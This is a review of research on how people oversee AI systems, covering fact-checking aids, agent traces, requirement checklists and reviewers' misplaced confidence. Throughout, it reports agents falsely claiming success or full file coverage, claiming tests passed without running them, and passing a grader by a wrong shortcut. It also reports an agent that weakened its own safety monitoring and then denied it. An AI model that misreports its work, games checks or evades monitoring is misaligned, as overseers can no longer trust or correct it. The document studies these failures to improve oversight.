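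An AI assistant can also give people evidence for checking a claim and leave the conclusion to them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared this with several fuller kinds of help. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

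Overall, 87.7% of the fact-checker's verdicts were correct, compared with 75.1% of people's. The researchers therefore concentrated on the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which it was least confident and only 60.5% of its verdicts were correct. Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output, and one group saw none of it.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
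|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no assistance |

Quotations helped people when the fact-checker was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right but caused overreliance when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, but a verdict alone did not significantly increase it. Another group saw two opposing arguments, which neither helped nor harmed them. Jain and colleagues suggest that these participants may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text.

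The quotations were partly independent of the AI fact-checker. Their wording came directly from web pages, but the AI chose which passages to show, and an AI trained to win approval could show only those that supported its view. The evidence may also have been sound in many cases where the verdict was wrong, which would make quotations look safer than they would be if the search were poor.

The researchers then used the AI's verdicts on the sentences where it was confident and people's majority votes on the rest. This raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3% when people worked unaided and 91.3% when they had quotations. People from earlier rounds could take part again in the round with quotations, so practice may explain some of the two-point gain.

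The kind of help that worked changed with practice. In a later round, people working alone were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than no help. A display that suits beginners may therefore need to be replaced as they improve.

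In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people answers instead of evidence. On questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right, but only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where they were wrong. The AI alone scored 37.7%, just 0.6 points below people who saw its suggestions.

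In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

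## Records of what an AI agent did

An AI agent that orders food or compares ticket prices opens websites, clicks buttons and fills in forms, so a person checking its work has to judge its actions as well as its reasoning. The record it leaves is called a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using traces from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent works in a web browser while the user watches or does something else.

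| Part of the trace | Where it comes from | Error it can expose | Error it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent, before it starts | A missing step | A planned step that the agent never carried out |
| Action descriptions | The agent, as it works | A poor choice of website | A click that had no effect |
| Summaries of several actions | The agent | A wrong turn in the overall route | A guessed number |
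| Screenshots | The browser | A page that contradicts the text | Anything off the screen or between two shots |
| Final answer | The agent | An implausible result | A plausible result from a bad method |

Only the screenshots are an independent display, and they are incomplete. Magentic-UI sometimes took a screenshot before the page had loaded, or cited text below the part of the page shown in the screenshot.

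In one task, people asked the agent to add a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant to an online shopping cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. An agent can record an item as added even if the website ignored its click, so the cart is better evidence of what the restaurant will deliver.

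### When an agent reports success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents wrongly claim success in simulated customer service, where a program can check whether the agent changed a database as it was supposed to. For example, an agent may tell a passenger it has refunded $686 when the database has no record of a refund. Agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks they failed. Across all 9,876 conversations, including the successful ones, about 6% ended with a false claim of success.

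When agents failed telecoms tasks, they claimed success only 3% of the time. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the system's state, which may have prevented false claims, but Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require more settings like this.

Agents also misreport how thoroughly they worked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had agents running on 12 AI models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, review collections of files. A file counted as read if the agent had read a single distinctive line of it, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate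 of agents that had covered every file.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares plans, logs and final reports from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The software that runs the agent records each action in the log, so the log is independent of the agent's account. Reports covered only about one action in eleven, which is expected because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. False claims are more serious than omissions. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files, not run them.

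An agent can also run real tests and conclude too much from them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that announced "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, although its code skipped a required step for some database tables. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) includes a complaint from a user who later found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that file as updated. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's own account.

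None of this requires intent to deceive, and Smyth and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about intent in their measure. But training on people's ratings could reward an agent for not reporting gaps if the raters don't open the logs.

Even a message from a website can be misleading. In a test reported in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged success response, and declared the task finished without checking the status of the order. A person who relied on a confirmation message could make the same mistake, so checking the order itself is safer.

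### Errors that people missed in the full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first watched 12 employees of a large technology firm run three tasks at once with the ordinary Magentic-UI interface. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes, and ten of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

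In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizers, although the section heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer.

Some participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said "I'm just gonna trust it", which looks like the strong form of automation bias. Others changed their standards to suit the result. A participant who received five of the six tuna recipes decided that five was "probably good enough". That decision was reasonable, but it makes it harder to say what counts as an error.

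Long traces discourage people from reading them. *HANSEL* (2026) analyzes 96 runs by web agents, which averaged about 12 steps and five pages per task. Only about three of the steps and two of the pages contained evidence for the answer. Passi and Singh (2026) give a more extreme example in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report from the research institute Data & Society. Five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, in a log of 7,230 words, to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east.

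### Flowcharts, citations and lists of requirements

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tested three shorter displays on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. Each display accompanied two wrong answers and one right one, and the full trace was always available.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation display contained a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. The third display listed the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

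| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers right when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Reviewers right when the answer was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on wrong answers | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |
| Average time on right answers | 320 seconds | 574 seconds | 492 seconds |

The list did best on both kinds of answer, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that they did not balance the tasks. Each display had its own questions, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. The percentages for wrong answers also imply only 23 judgments per display, so the flowchart and the list differ by six judgments. Reviewers could answer "insufficient information", which counted as correct for both wrong answers shown with citations but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

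The list was also the slowest display, averaging 525 seconds compared with about 390 for each of the others. Some participants had trouble connecting it to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The extra reading may have helped them as much as the list did.

Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Opening a review site, checking the ratings and reading the reviews is a sensible way to find hikes in Yellowstone that parents recommend. A flowchart of those steps looks right even if the agent misread a review or stopped too early.

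A flowchart can help people notice that an agent skipped a step. One participant, for example, rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A flowchart is much less useful for noticing that the agent carried out a step badly. That may be why the flowchart did worst here, even though students checking arithmetic did well with a graph. The arithmetic graph contained every number and operation they needed to check.

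Comparing an agent's report with its plan is a poor way to find such errors. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when agents followed their plans, their reports matched what they had done. The further the agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plans instead of the logs. A report that matches the plan could therefore reassure a reader just when the agent has done something else. The study's measure is coarse, because most reports make only a few claims and it compares types of action, such as reading or editing, rather than details.

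### The museum tickets as a checklist

The question about annual passes shows what a list of assumptions can add. A family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, wants to know how much an annual pass would save them on four visits. Suppose a day ticket costs $30 for an adult and $20 for the five-year-old, the two-year-old gets in free, and a family pass costs $200. Four visits at $80 each cost $320, so the pass saves $120.

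The requirements are easy to write down before the agent starts. The agent has to count the right people, use the right price for each age, multiply by four visits and subtract the price of the pass. It can meet all of these requirements and still give this family the wrong figure. The prices in the table are made up, but the last column gives the number of people in the original aquarium task who noticed each problem without a list.

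| What the list would show | What might be true instead | Saving in that case | Noticed without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth price not found, estimated at $20 | The price is $26 | $144 | 3 people, of the 6 affected |
| Assumes the family lives outside Washington State | Residents pay $5 less per ticket | $60 | 2 people |
| Assumes the same prices every day | Weekend tickets cost $6 more | $192 | 3 people |

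The arithmetic is correct in every row, so redoing the sums would not reveal any of these problems. The family can check the residency assumption immediately because they know where they live. They also know which days they usually go out, although the three people who noticed the daily prices wanted to handle them differently, for example by using an average or the weekend price. The youth price takes more work to check because someone has to find it on the aquarium's website.

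People are unlikely to guess these assumptions, because a website's layout can determine them. On the aquarium's site, visitors have to tick a box to get the resident price, and the agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. The Seattle Children's Museum puts all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the same family were residents.

A list exposes an assumption only if its writer knows about the assumption and includes it. The researchers wrote these lists by hand, and they ticked a requirement if the agent had recorded it as met in the trace, even wrongly. If the agent had recorded its $20 estimate as the official price, the list would have shown a tick. Like a formal specification, a list can also leave out something the user cares about, such as whether the pass admits a guest. Such omissions may be more likely if an agent trained to win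 approval writes its own list.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that combined the list with the full trace. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent could not confirm it, or a red cross if the agent had found evidence against it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot.

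Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. One wrong answer gave the saving on passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art as $195 instead of $265. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces. They report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

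| | Ordinary trace | New interface | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Participants found errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so chance could explain it. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because participants rejected none of the correct answers, compared with two when they used the ordinary trace.

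The rise in confidence is more worrying, because someone unsure about an answer may look again or ask a colleague. The finding rests on only 11 missed errors with each interface, and the interval barely excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed, since some ticks marked requirements that the agent had not met. They also note that participants could use the browser freely and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday life.

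A larger experiment also found that people who miss errors are still confident in the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a planted defect but passed the supplied tests, which participants had been told covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the faulty programs they submitted, and were almost as confident about those programs as about the ones they had fixed.

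The time people spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they presumably spent some of the extra time on the repair. They also rated their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect. An employer who wants to know whether a review was adequate might therefore learn more by asking what the reviewer checked than how sure they are.

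Seeing the agent fail a test seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

### A right number from the wrong method

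Checking the state of a shopping cart or a database can show whether an agent produced the right result, but in science the method matters too. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them.

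That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the calculation. On another group of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

Passi and Singh describe an agent's explanation of its own actions as a poor substitute for a reliable record, because it may be incomplete or false in ways that are hard to detect. The laboratory's lead researcher used a simple graph for another task, in which an agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. The graph plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something is wrong with the data.

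The graph would not reveal every mistake. Python counts video frames from 0, and MATLAB, another programming language, counts them from 1. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this will attach every label to the wrong frame. The lines would still alternate and the program would run without an error message, so the researcher would have to check a few labels against the video to find the mistake.

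Passi and Singh argue that putting a person in charge of an agent does not by itself make oversight effective. A pause button, for example, is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. They say overseers need a chance to step in, but also need to understand the system, see what it is doing and be able to control it. Otherwise, overseers may take the blame for failures they had no practical way to prevent. The argument draws on observation and interviews, so it explains how oversight can fail but does not estimate how often.

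They recommend that developers let users click on part of an answer to see the steps behind it, and that employers give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final interface already linked requirements to the evidence for them, but people caught no more wrong answers with it. More time might help more, judging by how long Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent on the defects they fixed, but extra checking reduces the time the agent saves.
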